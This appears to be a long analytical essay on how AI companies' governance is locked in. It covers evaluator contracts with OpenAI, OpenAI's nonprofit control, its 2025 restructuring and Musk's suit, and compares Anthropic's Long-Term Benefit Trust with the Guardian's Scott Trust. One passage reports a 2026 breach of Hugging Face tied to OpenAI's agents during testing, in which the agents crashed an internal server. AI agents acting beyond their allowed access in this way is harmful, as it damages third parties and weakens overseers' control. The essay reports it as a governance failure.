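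Readers can't tell from the disclosure whether the 32 percent came from one person or fifty, which affects how easily Transluce could lose the money. The policy also counts only donors who worked at an AI company when they gave, so the figure would omit a founder who left Anthropic in May and donated her Anthropic fortune in June. Counting former employees who still own shares would fix this and answer much of Bak-Coleman's concern about donors.

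Transluce can revise the policy at any time and last did so on November 3, ten days before it announced the pilot. But neither Transluce nor OpenAI can change their contract without the other's agreement.

### What a company can't take back

OpenAI could still frustrate a good deal of that contract once the work is under way.

| Term | Could the company take it back midway? |
|---|---|
| A fee it has already paid in full | No |
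| Permission to publish the terms of the work | No, once the evaluator has published them |
| Delivery of the full findings to a board committee | Not after delivery, but it could end the work before then |
| Access to models, logs and staff | Yes, by closing the evaluator's accounts |
| Further access on request | It never promised any |
| Redactions and confirmation of employees' statements | It decides after learning what the evaluator wants to publish |
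| A follow-up assessment | Yes, if the two sides haven't agreed on the details |

The most dependable of these protections is a public announcement made before the work begins. On November 13, three weeks before its staff were due to start, Transluce announced what it would examine and under what conditions. If OpenAI ends their work in January, journalists will know that a report is missing. Epoch had no such protection in 2024. Neither did readers of METR's Frontier Risk Report, since a company could have withdrawn from it without the public knowing.

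Suing over lost access would probably achieve little, because a court would probably award the evaluator money rather than restore its access, as it would with a dismissed research director. Transluce charges no fee, so it would also struggle to show that it had lost much. A paid evaluator is in a stronger position here, especially if it collects the whole fee at the start.

Evaluators could adapt the method of Schelling's house buyer. Before the work begins, the company would deposit a large sum with a third party, which would pass the money to another evaluator if the company ended the work early without stating a security reason. The sum would have to be a plausible estimate of the cost of a replacement assessment, because American courts often refuse to enforce contract penalties. The contract should also let the evaluator publish its findings to date if the company ends the work early,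 and should provide for the report's automatic release on a fixed date unless the company has objected to particular passages.

Someone other than the company would still have to settle disputes over those passages. At OpenAI, Transluce can appeal to company executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee. That committee is part of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so the appeal protects Transluce only to the extent that the board is independent of the company it controls.

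## OpenAI: a nonprofit's charter and control of a company

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, so the OpenAI Foundation is older than the company it controls. OpenAI builds AI rather than checking other developers' systems, but its founders tried harder than most to keep investors from changing its purpose, and later investors had billions of dollars at stake in a change. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and took him back within five days. A year later OpenAI's leaders proposed to end the nonprofit's control of the company, and the attorneys general of Delaware and California got them to preserve part of that control.

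### What the founders locked

Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most economically valuable work better than people, benefits all of humanity. The founding certificate irrevocably dedicated the nonprofit's property to its charitable purposes and barred private persons from profiting.

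In April 2018 OpenAI published a charter, a short statement of principles. It includes an unusual promise that if another AI project shares OpenAI's values, cares about safety and is close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with that project and start helping it. OpenAI's leaders worried that developers would otherwise race through the last stage of the work without time for precautions.

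Donors gave the nonprofit only about $130 million of the $1 billion it had announced in 2015, and training large models was becoming expensive. In 2019 OpenAI therefore created a company that could take investors' money and put the nonprofit's board in charge of it. The company also capped what investors could earn. Those in the first round could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit.

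| Lock | What it guarded against | Who could undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate of 2015 | Insiders taking the charity's assets for themselves | The board, subject to the attorneys general |
| Charter of 2018 | A race to AGI without time for safety | The board |
| Nonprofit control of the company, 2019 | Investors replacing the leaders or setting the strategy | The board |
| Profit caps, 2019 | Investors keeping a windfall from AGI | The board and the investors together |
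| Exclusion of AGI from Microsoft's license | Microsoft selling AGI whether or not that was good for humanity | The board and Microsoft together |

Investors could not remove any of these safeguards without the board's consent. But the board chose its own members, so the safeguards depended on a few directors being willing and able to resist pressure.

### Five days in November 2023

The board had six members, including Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

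- On Friday, November 17, the other four dismissed Altman, stating that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They were the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. They also removed Brockman as chair, and he quit that day. Microsoft, which had promised OpenAI about $13 billion, learned of the decision just before the public did.
- Over the weekend, investors and executives pressed for Altman's return. The talks failed on Sunday night, and the board appointed its second interim chief executive in three days. Microsoft then offered Altman and Brockman a new research lab of their own.
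- On Monday, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them to Microsoft unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed it too. Some investors considered suing.
- Late on Tuesday, the board agreed to take Altman back. Sutskever, McCauley and Toner gave up their seats. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined him, with Taylor as chair.

The law firm WilmerHale reviewed Altman's firing for the new board and concluded in March 2024 that the old board had acted within its discretion, although Altman's conduct had not required his removal. He rejoined the board that month. The Decoder attributes the firing to directors' doubts about his leadership and his influence over company decisions. No funder is known to have provoked it, so the firing tested whether the board could use its power at all.

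The nonprofit's board could not make its 2023 firing of Sam Altman last, because its power covered only what the company owned. OpenAI's researchers were free to resign, and Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI's computing and had a license to its technology, could have hired the staff and carried on their work. The firing also put in doubt a deal in which employees were about to sell shares at a valuation of around $86 billion.

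Toner reportedly told executives that letting the company collapse could be consistent with the mission. In principle she was right, since the nonprofit owed its duty to humanity, not the company. But this collapse would have sent the researchers to an ordinary corporation with no nonprofit above it. The directors could have kept legal control of a company with few employees left while the work continued elsewhere under weaker rules.

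The directors also needlessly weakened their position by never explaining the dismissal in detail and not lining up a permanent successor. Better preparation might have kept more employees on their side, though probably not enough. An institute with a strong legal power would gain more from having a second supplier of computing, and staff whose savings do not depend on the outcome of such a dispute, than from better preparation.

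### Why a charity's assets stay bound

The nonprofit formally remained in control after Altman's return. Removing that control was harder than reversing his dismissal, because the law restricts what a charity's directors can do with its assets.

A charity must use the money people give it for the purpose for which they gave it. Its directors may change strategy or sell the charity's business at a fair price, but the proceeds remain tied to that purpose. The directors generally need a court's permission to spend the proceeds on something else, and that permission is hard to get unless the original purpose has become impossible or impractical. When Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit health insurer, became a for-profit company in the 1990s, it had to endow two charitable foundations with about $3 billion.

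Somebody must be able to enforce this. An ordinary trust has named beneficiaries who can sue a trustee for misusing the money. A charity's beneficiaries are the public, and a member of the public normally can't sue on everyone's behalf, so the state's attorney general sues instead. OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity," according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general also supervises charities from other states that hold assets in California, where OpenAI has its headquarters. OpenAI therefore had two public enforcers, the attorneys general of Delaware and California.

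This arrangement partly answers Hobbes's objection that whoever can bind himself can also release himself. OpenAI's directors could rewrite their own policies but could not release the charity's assets from its mission, and the officials who could challenge them in court did not depend on OpenAI's investors.

### The restructuring

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning the company into a public benefit corporation that would run the business itself. The nonprofit would keep some shares and hire staff for charitable work in health care, education and science. Investors in a funding round that October could reportedly take back $6.6 billion if OpenAI did not restructure within two years. In 2025 the Japanese investor SoftBank agreed to invest up to $40 billion but reserved the right to cut that to $20 billion if the restructuring was not complete by the end of the year.

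The plan raised two legal questions. One was whether the nonprofit would get a fair price. Reports in January 2025 put its proposed stake at about $30 billion, or 9 to 19 percent of the company, depending on the valuation. The next month Musk, by then a competitor, offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets. The board refused, but the offer made $30 billion look low.

The other question was whether any price could be enough. Blue Cross could sell an insurance business and use the money to improve people's health. But OpenAI's purpose was to make sure that AGI turns out well, and controlling a company that might build it could serve that purpose better than money could. That argument seems right to me as far as purpose goes, though a nonprofit that controlled a laboratory too poor to compete would have had little influence over AGI.

 

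OpenAI changed its plan under pressure from the public and the attorneys general. In May 2025 it announced that the nonprofit would stay in control, and in September *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC* (Taylor, 2025) put the nonprofit's stake above $100 billion. OpenAI completed the restructuring on October 28. The table draws on *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a group of lawyers and a former OpenAI employee who had campaigned against the plan.

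| | From 2019 | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control | Full control of the company | None beyond a minority shareholder's | Appoints the company's directors and can veto safety decisions |
| Mission and profit | Mission first | Directors balance the two, at best | Mission alone on safety and security, a balance elsewhere |
| Nonprofit's financial claim | About 2 percent, plus all profits above the caps | Roughly 9 to 19 percent | 26 percent, worth $130 billion, plus a right to more shares if their value rises tenfold within 15 years |
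| Control of AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit | Not mentioned | No special right |

The restructuring removed the profit caps. TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* quotes OpenAI's explanation that caps had made sense when one AGI project looked likely to dominate, but not in a world with many. But with many competitors, few investors would ever earn 100 times their money, so keeping the caps would have cost them little. Investors who insisted on removing the caps presumably thought such returns were possible. OpenAI never published the details of the caps, so outsiders can't calculate what the nonprofit gave up. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* cites Mowshowitz's estimate that a fair exchange would have left the nonprofit with more than half of the shares.

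### What the attorneys general obtained

Neither attorney general formally approved the deal. They agreed not to object to it, on conditions that OpenAI accepted in writing. The main ones appear in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025):

- Only the nonprofit's board can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
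- The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model, even one that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow. Its chair may not sit on the company's board.
- Within a year, at least one other director must also serve only on the nonprofit's board.
- The company needs the nonprofit's written approval to change its mission or sell itself, and California must get 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents.
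- The company must publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year.

A court in San Francisco can settle disputes over the memorandum, and neither side can end it alone, so it is much more binding than a policy on a website.

This arrangement still has gaps. The nonprofit's powers come from a special class of shares, which its board may give up at any time. The requirement to notify California does not name giving up the shares, though that would probably count as a change of control. Notice also gives the state time to sue, but no veto. Other shareholders can remove company directors by a two-thirds vote, up to a third of the board in any 12 months. If votes are proportional to shares, doing so without the nonprofit would take about 90 percent of the shares it doesn't own, which makes this difficult for now.

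California had its own economic interest in the deal. The memorandum's preamble praises OpenAI for creating thousands of jobs in the state, and its first numbered commitment is to keep the company's headquarters there. An elected official who wants a company to stay is less willing to fight a long lawsuit against it, though that does not mean the attorney general went easy on safety.

### Musk's lawsuit

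Musk had given OpenAI roughly $40 million. In 2024 he sued Altman, Brockman and OpenAI, arguing that his gifts had created a charitable trust and that the defendants had broken it by building a for-profit business. He wanted the court to remove Altman and undo the conversion.

A donor usually can't sue to enforce a completed gift, since that is the attorney general's job. To get around this, Musk argued that he had given the money for a specific charitable purpose. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers let the claim go to trial, which was a success for a private donor, but the case ended on a different issue.

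On May 18, 2026, after three weeks of testimony, nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The judge adopted their advisory verdict and dismissed the claims, as Michigan Public (2026) reported. The time limit for a breach of charitable trust was three years. According to the Daily Journal, the judge had earlier refused to end the case on this ground because Musk's account of events put his claims within the limit, but the jurors did not accept that account.

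The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* notes that the verdict concerned timing. The jurors never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its purpose, so OpenAI's lawyer claimed too much in saying afterward that they had found Musk's stories to be "stories, not facts." The verdict also did not settle which donors may enforce a charity's purpose. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, according to DW (2026).

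The time limit on private lawsuits can make them unreliable protection for a charter. OpenAI created its company in 2019, took a further $10 billion from Microsoft in 2023 and restructured in 2025. When an organization changes this gradually, a donor may not see a reason to sue until the deadline for challenging the first steps has passed. California's attorney general has ten years to sue over a breach of a charitable trust, and so can wait to see where the steps are leading.

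### The first year of the new structure

The safety committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, testified at Musk's trial that the committee had formally asked for delays to two models and had met no resistance. He said its requests for more information had delayed others. Not For Private Gain (2026) welcomed these interventions but noted that nobody outside OpenAI knows when or why they happened.

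The group was more worried about the breach of Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity by its agents to a test on June 27 but advised that the test did not need to stop. They resumed similar tests on July 7, after the agents had crashed an internal server. OpenAI has not disclosed whether the committee knew any of this at the time. The power to halt releases, like a test of a finished model, comes too late to prevent such a breach unless the committee also hears about problems in testing.

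The committee consists of part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them oversee the company. In September 2026 the nonprofit had no chief executive. Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the nonprofit at the trial as a "grantmaking organization" and the company as the part of OpenAI that ensures safety.

Until at least the summer, every director of the nonprofit except Kolter also sat on the company's board. A director who sits on both boards and votes on whether to remove the company's leaders is voting on her own colleagues and on decisions she helped make. In July OpenAI added two bank chief executives to both boards, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, whose companies are OpenAI customers. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) linked their appointments to a possible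 stock market debut in 2027.

In September Paul Christiano joined the nonprofit's board and its safety committee, according to a Ukrainian report by Сизов (2026), *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*. Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began, and he wrote on joining that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control to an acceptable level. He would meet the condition for a second separate director as long as he stays off the company's board. He can ask hard questions, but the other directors can outvote him.

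The nonprofit's wealth also gives it a reason to be lenient. It began 2025 with about $14 million and ended the year with about $167 billion in OpenAI shares and rights to shares, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which quotes a New York Times report on the nonprofit's tax filing. If halting a model cut the company's value by a tenth, the nonprofit would lose about $14 billion on its shares alone. Its right to extra shares also rewards speed, because it pays off only if the share price rises tenfold by a deadline. The nonprofit could reduce this conflict by gradually selling shares while keeping its special voting rights, which do not depend on how much of the company it owns.

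### What a stock market listing would change

OpenAI announced on June 8, 2026 that it had filed confidentially for a stock market listing but had not decided when to list. *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (O'Brien, 2026) put the company's value at $852 billion. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the nonprofit's appointment rights and the committee's veto would survive a listing. Those powers could survive, since many listed companies have a class of shares with special voting rights.

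New shares would dilute the nonprofit's stake. If it fell from 26 to 20 percent, shareholders who wanted to remove a director would need about 83 percent of the other shares instead of 90.

A listing would also let more shareholders sue. Under Delaware law, shareholders of a private public benefit corporation need 2 percent of its shares to sue over how directors balance profit against the public benefit. At OpenAI's current value, that is about $17 billion. In a listed company, $2 million of shares is enough. This could help shareholders who want to hold OpenAI to its mission, but investors who think the directors care too little about profit could also sue. The rule that directors consider only the mission gives them a defense only on safety and security decisions, and OpenAI has not published its definition of "safety and security."

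### Whether the lock failed

Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. Much of the record supports him. The one time the board openly defied the company's investors, by firing Sam Altman, it ended up reinstating him and losing three of its members. Two years later, the profit caps and the nonprofit's claim on AGI were gone, and the mission took priority only on safety and security. The new structure is plainly weaker than the one it replaced, though OpenAI described it in its restructuring announcement as "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry."

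The lock helped, judging by the December 2024 plan, under which the nonprofit would have had no say over the company's directors or its models. The nonprofit kept its say over both because two officials could take OpenAI to court over a purpose written down in 2015, and neither needed OpenAI's money to keep their job. Kolter's testimony about the delayed models is evidence, though thin, that this control has some practical effect.

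The second reading is closer to the truth, but the attorneys general deserve more of the credit than the board. Most of the directors who approved the weaker structure now also run the company that structure is supposed to restrain. OpenAI's charter would have been harder to loosen if people with no seat at the company and no shares in it had held the special voting rights. At its rival Anthropic, a trust whose members own no Anthropic stock has the power to appoint directors.

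## Ownership trusts: the Guardian and Anthropic

The Scott Trust has owned the British newspaper the Guardian since 1936. It appoints the editor and has about £1.3 billion to cover the paper's losses. Anthropic, which listed its shares in November 2026, has a Long-Term Benefit Trust whose members elect most of its directors but have no money to give the company. The founders of both governance trusts wanted them to protect a purpose from people with a financial interest in changing it.

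### Why the Scotts gave away their newspaper

C. P. Scott edited what was then the Manchester Guardian for 57 years and bought it in 1907. He died in January 1932, and his son Edward, who had succeeded him as editor, drowned that April. Control passed to the surviving son, John. If John died too, the tax on his estate might force the family to sell the paper. In 1936 John gave the ordinary shares to trustees, and the family kept no financial interest beyond its salaries. His legal adviser, the future Lord Chancellor Gavin Simonds, told him that giving up a property right like this was repugnant to English law.

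The trustees reorganized the trust twice. By 1948 tax law had changed, and they feared that the original deed no longer protected the paper. John Scott signed a new one and gave up his sole right to appoint trustees, who have chosen their own successors ever since. English law does not let a private trust last forever, so in 2008 the trustees moved the assets into a company, Scott Trust Limited. Its directors hold the shares, and its constitution forbids it to pay them dividends.

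The trust's central objective is "to secure the financial and editorial independence of the Guardian in perpetuity." The same clause requires the paper to stay free of party ties, keep to its liberal tradition and run efficiently as a profit-seeking business. A new editor's only instruction is to carry on "on the same lines and in the same spirit as heretofore."

No investor can change these terms, but the directors might be able to. British company law generally lets all of a company's members, acting together, change even the entrenched parts of its constitution. The ban on dividends therefore depends partly on at least one director refusing to repeal it, which makes it safer than a policy that a board can drop by majority vote.

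### What the Scott Trust protected

The first serious threat came in 1966, when the company's chairman, John's son Laurence Scott, wanted to merge the loss-making Guardian with The Times. The editor, Alastair Hetherington, fought the plan, the trust's chairman, Laurence's cousin Richard Scott, opposed it, and the Guardian stayed independent. Ordinary shareholders losing money would probably have welcomed a merger.

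In 2015 HSBC, a large advertiser, paused its ads in the Guardian after the Guardian and other newspapers reported that the bank's Swiss arm had helped clients evade tax. The Guardian kept reporting the story. The same month Peter Oborne, a political commentator, resigned from the Daily Telegraph and accused it of playing down the story to keep HSBC's advertising. The Telegraph, which belonged to a wealthy family, denied this. If Oborne was right, HSBC put pressure on two newspapers and only the one without a private owner resisted, though the Guardian's editors might have done the same under any owner.

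Savings make it easier to resist advertisers. Most of the Guardian's savings came from Auto Trader, a magazine of used-car advertisements. The Guardian's parent company sold its last stake in Auto Trader in 2014 for £619 million and put the proceeds into an endowment.

As advertisers moved to Google and Facebook, the group made an operating loss of about £69 million in the year to spring 2016, and its endowment fell by about £100 million in a few months, to roughly £740 million. Operating losses of £69 million a year would have used up the endowment in less than 11 years, ignoring investment returns. Managers announced that they would cut costs by a fifth over three years, and they cut about 250 jobs. The paper also asked readers for voluntary payments instead of charging them for its website. In the year to spring 2019, the paper just about broke even.

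The losses came back, but the trust can afford them. In the year to March 2024 the group spent £36.5 million more than it took in, about 2.8 percent of the current £1.3 billion endowment. That endowment could pay out £52 million a year at the 4 percent rate used earlier for the research institute.

### The sale of the Observer

In 1993 the trust bought the Observer, a Sunday newspaper founded in 1791. In September 2024 the Guardian's managers disclosed that they were negotiating to sell it to Tortoise Media, a small news company started by James Harding, a former editor of The Times. Staff at both newspapers objected that Tortoise was losing money and had far less financial backing than the Scott Trust. They called the sale a betrayal of the trust's commitment to the Observer. In December they went on strike twice, for two days each time, in the first strikes at the Guardian in more than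 50 years.

The trust approved the sale on December 6, between the two strikes. It took a 9 percent stake in Tortoise, which promised to invest £25 million in the paper. The trust's chairman, Ole Jacob Sunde, argued that the deal gave the Observer the best chance of a secure future. Tortoise took over in April 2025.

The journalists' complaint was reasonable, but the trust broke none of its own rules, because the Guardian is the only newspaper its purpose clause names. In 2010 the trust's company had also sold the Manchester Evening News to a rival publisher, even though that paper's profits had kept the Guardian going for decades. A purpose clause protects only what it names, and the trustees may give up anything else if they think that will serve the purpose.

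The dispute also showed that the trust answers to nobody outside it. The trustees choose their successors, and the staff had no vote on the sale and no right to enforce the clause. The staff could only strike, and the trustees went ahead anyway. John Scott designed the trust to resist owners and politicians, but its structure also lets the trustees override the paper's own journalists.

### How Anthropic's trust works

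Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, but its founders, who had left OpenAI, thought this form of company was too weak by itself. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* points out that the law permits directors to consider the public's interests but gives only stockholders the right to elect, remove and sue them. The founders therefore added a stockholder with different interests, a trust with five trustees. In 2023 the company gave the trust a new class of stock, Class T, which carries the right to elect some of the directors.

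The trustees may not have a financial stake in Anthropic. The company's board picked the original five, and since then the trustees have appointed their own successors, as the Scott trustees do. They must consult the company's directors and chief executive before making an appointment. Trustees serve one-year terms with no limit on renewals. Their fellow trustees decide on renewals, so Anthropic can't reward a compliant trustee with another year.

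The trust gets advance notice of some decisions that could change the company. For example, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a 2024 post on the blog AI Lab Watch, reports that the founding document gave the trustees five days to respond before a sale of half or more of the votes. Notice is weaker than a veto because a trustee who objects has to act through the directors the trust has chosen, and five days isn't long. Trustees can also ask for any information they reasonably need, although Anthropic may withhold some of it, such as confidential customer data.

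Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who worked on the trust as Anthropic's outside lawyers, describe its design in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). They classify it as a purpose trust, which has a goal instead of beneficiaries. They write that if the trustees neglect that goal, the company can sue, as can groups of stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. At OpenAI, by contrast, two attorneys general could enforce the nonprofit's purpose. Anthropic and its investors would have little reason to sue if the trustees became too lenient toward the company.

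### Can investors switch it off?

The main criticism of the trust appeared in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. Anthropic had written that sufficiently large supermajorities of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent, but had not said how large. Without that number, outsiders could not tell whether the trust could do anything investors disliked.

The designers acknowledge this power, and Morley and colleagues call it a failsafe that protects stockholders against the trustees. Anthropic says that the trust is an experiment, that people rarely get such things right on the first try, and that the required majority rises over time as the stakes grow. The argument has some force, since a self-appointing body that nobody can correct may go wrong in ways its founders did not foresee. But letting investors use the failsafe whenever the trustees cost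 them money would defeat the purpose of having trustees.

The answer depends on the thresholds, and the post on the certificate found them in documents obtained from the state of Delaware. From November 2025, changing the trust's rights took one of two majorities:

- 85 percent of all the general voting power, leaving out the trust's own shares.
- Three-quarters of the founders' voting shares, together with half of the shares from the company's first investment round and three-quarters of the voting shares that later investors had bought.

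Before that date, 75 percent was enough, or simple majorities of the same three groups. The certificate also required the consent of at least 75 percent of the board, which the earlier criticism had missed. On a board of seven, that means six directors. The trust elects four, so at least three of the directors it elected would have to agree to weaken the trust, and the trustees could replace them first.

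On this evidence, the word "powerless" was too strong. The missing evidence was in the trust agreement, a separate contract that Anthropic had not published. Morley and colleagues write that all the documents use a single set of amendment procedures, which suggests that the thresholds match, but readers had to rely on the lawyers' account. In October 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops 2026) examined a newer version of the certificate and found no way for other stockholders to override the trust, so its author inferred that any such mechanism must be in the trust agreement. The certificate also refers to an unpublished voting agreement, which might limit whom the trust can appoint.

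The post also raised the concern that stockholders could use their right to enforce the trust to take it over. Its author later heard from an independent source that this right is a normal feature of Delaware law and matters only if the trustees break the trust's rules.

Anthropic's stated purpose has also changed once. Willison (2026) found that the 2021 certificate committed the company to developing AI for humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement", while later versions refer to humanity's long-term benefit. The change looks harmless, and the newer wording may better fit concerns about catastrophe, but Anthropic had no trust in place yet and could make the change without asking anyone outside the company.

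### What the share listing changed

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, describes five classes of stock with different rights. The table combines the filing with the final terms that Zinner (2026) reports in *Anthropic After the IPO*.

| Holder | Class | Vote | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | T | Elects and removes four of the seven directors, with a condition on one | None |
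| The seven co-founders, through a joint company | F (one share) | 50.1 percent of the general vote, which elects the other three directors | None from this share |
| Other employees | E | A few limited matters | None |
| Public investors | A | The remaining 49.9 percent of the general vote | Yes |
| Amazon, Google and other business partners | N | None, except where the law requires one | Yes |

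Investors have therefore lost most of the influence that worried the critics. Public shareholders cannot win a general vote against united founders, and Amazon and Google, with 14.6 and 13.4 percent of the stock, have no vote. The founders are now best placed to change the trust. If the old 85 percent rule still applied, they would need about 70 percent of the public investors' votes to reach that threshold, while all the public investors together would fall far short of it.

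They also have an easier way to limit it. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report, describes a condition on one of the trust's four seats. If the trustees nominate someone for that seat, or try to remove its holder without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and send the decision to an employee vote.

That seat decides who has the majority. Suppose the trustees think a new model is too dangerous to release and the founders disagree. The trustees win by four votes to three if all four of the trust's directors follow them, but lose by the same margin if the director in the special seat sides with the founders. The trustees can try to replace that director, but the committee can ask the employees, many of whom own shares that might fall in value if the release stopped. Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the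 founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

According to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report published by KSL, the Nasdaq stock exchange treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" because the trust elects most of its board. Anthropic is therefore exempt from the usual requirement that independent directors make up the nominating committee. It has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee, though she is a founder and the sister of the chief executive, Dario Amodei. As a check on the trust, the committee also receives advance notice when the trustees choose a new trustee.

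Employees have a claim to a say because they see more of the company's work than five part-time trustees, and they could stop the trust from installing an unsuitable director. They will also influence a crisis even without a formal vote, as more than 700 OpenAI employees did when the board fired Sam Altman in 2023. But employees are poor judges of a decision that would cost them money. The trustees would have been in a stronger position if employees had only been able to delay a removal.

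Once most of the founders are gone, their special share disappears and the board splits into three groups that serve staggered three-year terms. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic then. Under Anthropic's plans, if the trust lost its own shares to someone outside its mission, the directors would still have to follow the public benefit provisions. Investors with at least $2 million of Anthropic's stock can sue over how directors balance public benefit against profit, as could investors with the same stake in OpenAI if it were listed.

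### Appointing directors slowly

The trustees have visibly used only their power to choose directors. The certificate set dates by which they could elect more of the board, and they usually did so late.

| Date | Seats the trust could fill | Its directors then serving |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2023 | 1 | None |
| July 2024 | 2 | Jay Kreps |
| November 2024 | 3 of 5 | Jay Kreps |
| May 2025 | 3 | Kreps and Reed Hastings |
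| February 2026 | 4 of 7 | Kreps, Hastings and Chris Liddell |
| April 2026 | 4 of 7 | Kreps, Hastings, Liddell and Vas Narasimhan |
| October 2026 | 4 of 7 | Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan |

The trust gained the right to elect a majority in November 2024, years before the final deadline of May 2027, because Anthropic had raised $6 billion sooner than planned. The trust took about a year and a half to use that right. Then Kreps resigned in May 2026, and the trustees gave up their majority by leaving a seat empty. This split the board evenly, with three directors from the trust and three others. Under the certificate in force before the listing, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, broke ties, so for at least five months he could have won a vote even if every director chosen by the trust opposed him. There is no sign that such a vote took place.

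The trustees were also slow to replace themselves. Jason Matheny, the head of the research organization RAND, left in December 2023, and Paul Christiano, who has since joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, left the following April. The trust then had three members instead of five until Richard Fontaine, a national security specialist, joined in June 2025. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a legal scholar, joined later but was no longer a trustee in October 2026. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reported the latest appointment five days before the listing documents became public. Four of the five seats are filled, by Stubbs, Fontaine, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the global health leader Neil Buddy Shah, who chairs the trust and is the only original trustee left.

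Mowshowitz describes the trust as "a good governance body, not an AI safety body." That description fits its present members, none of whom is known mainly for work on AI. The directors they have chosen have run companies such as Netflix and Novartis or, in Liddell's case, worked in Trump's White House, so they know how to question a chief executive. But in 2023 Anthropic described the trust's job as handling extreme events, such as the release of a model that might cause a catastrophe. Judging such an event takes technical knowledge or advisers who have it.

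### The Pentagon dispute

The strongest public pressure on Anthropic so far came from a customer, the US government. Anthropic's defense contract, worth up to $200 million, barred the use of its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that the company allow all lawful uses. Dario Amodei refused. On February 27 Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth moved to label the company a supply chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers that might endanger national security.

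The label threatened Anthropic more than the lost contract did, because it could scare off military contractors that used Claude. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in San Francisco blocked the government's measures. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation. Later that year, Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO* noted that Amodei had nevertheless visited the White House to discuss the company's Mythos model.

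Anthropic kept its restrictions, but nothing public suggests that the trustees had any part in the decision. Amodei spoke for the company and wanted to refuse, so the trust had no one to overrule. The trust exists for the opposite case, in which the chief executive wants to accept the money and somebody has to stop him. The trustees appointed Liddell that same month, but there is no evidence of a connection. The dispute is better evidence of the founders' willingness to lose a customer than of the trust's strength.

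### Investors without votes

Large investors can influence a company that needs their money even without votes. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on Anthropic's revenue. A director who wanted to hold back a profitable model would have to consider how that might affect the next payment. Zinner cautions that such terms don't show that any supplier has used them to press Anthropic.

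The trustees should have had notice of some of these arrangements, depending on how the rules define an important change, but there is no sign that they objected to any. There is also no public account of what they did about the listing, so they may have bargained hard over its terms or simply accepted them. The listing kept their four seats but added the employees' vote and gave the founders a majority of the general vote. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, complained four days before the filing that the trust's governing terms were still secret. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, asked on the day of the listing who would get to say no when safety and profit conflict. The trustees can say no only through the directors, and the evidence so far doesn't show whether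 they would.

### An owner with money and a body with votes

The Scott Trust can pay for the Guardian's principled decisions. When HSBC stopped advertising in the paper, the trust had enough savings to cover the lost revenue for years. Anthropic's trustees can elect directors who will hold back a model, but they can't replace the revenue it would have earned.

Zinner puts Anthropic's contractual commitments at $70.7 billion for the 12 months after September 2026, nearly all for computing. At a 4 percent annual payout, the trust would need an endowment of almost $1.8 trillion to cover that, more than the $1.5 trillion that investors expected the whole company to be worth. No trust could support a frontier AI company from its endowment the way the Guardian's trust supports the newspaper. The roughly $117 billion that Anthropic kept from the listing would cover such commitments for about 20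 months, but the board and the managers control that money.

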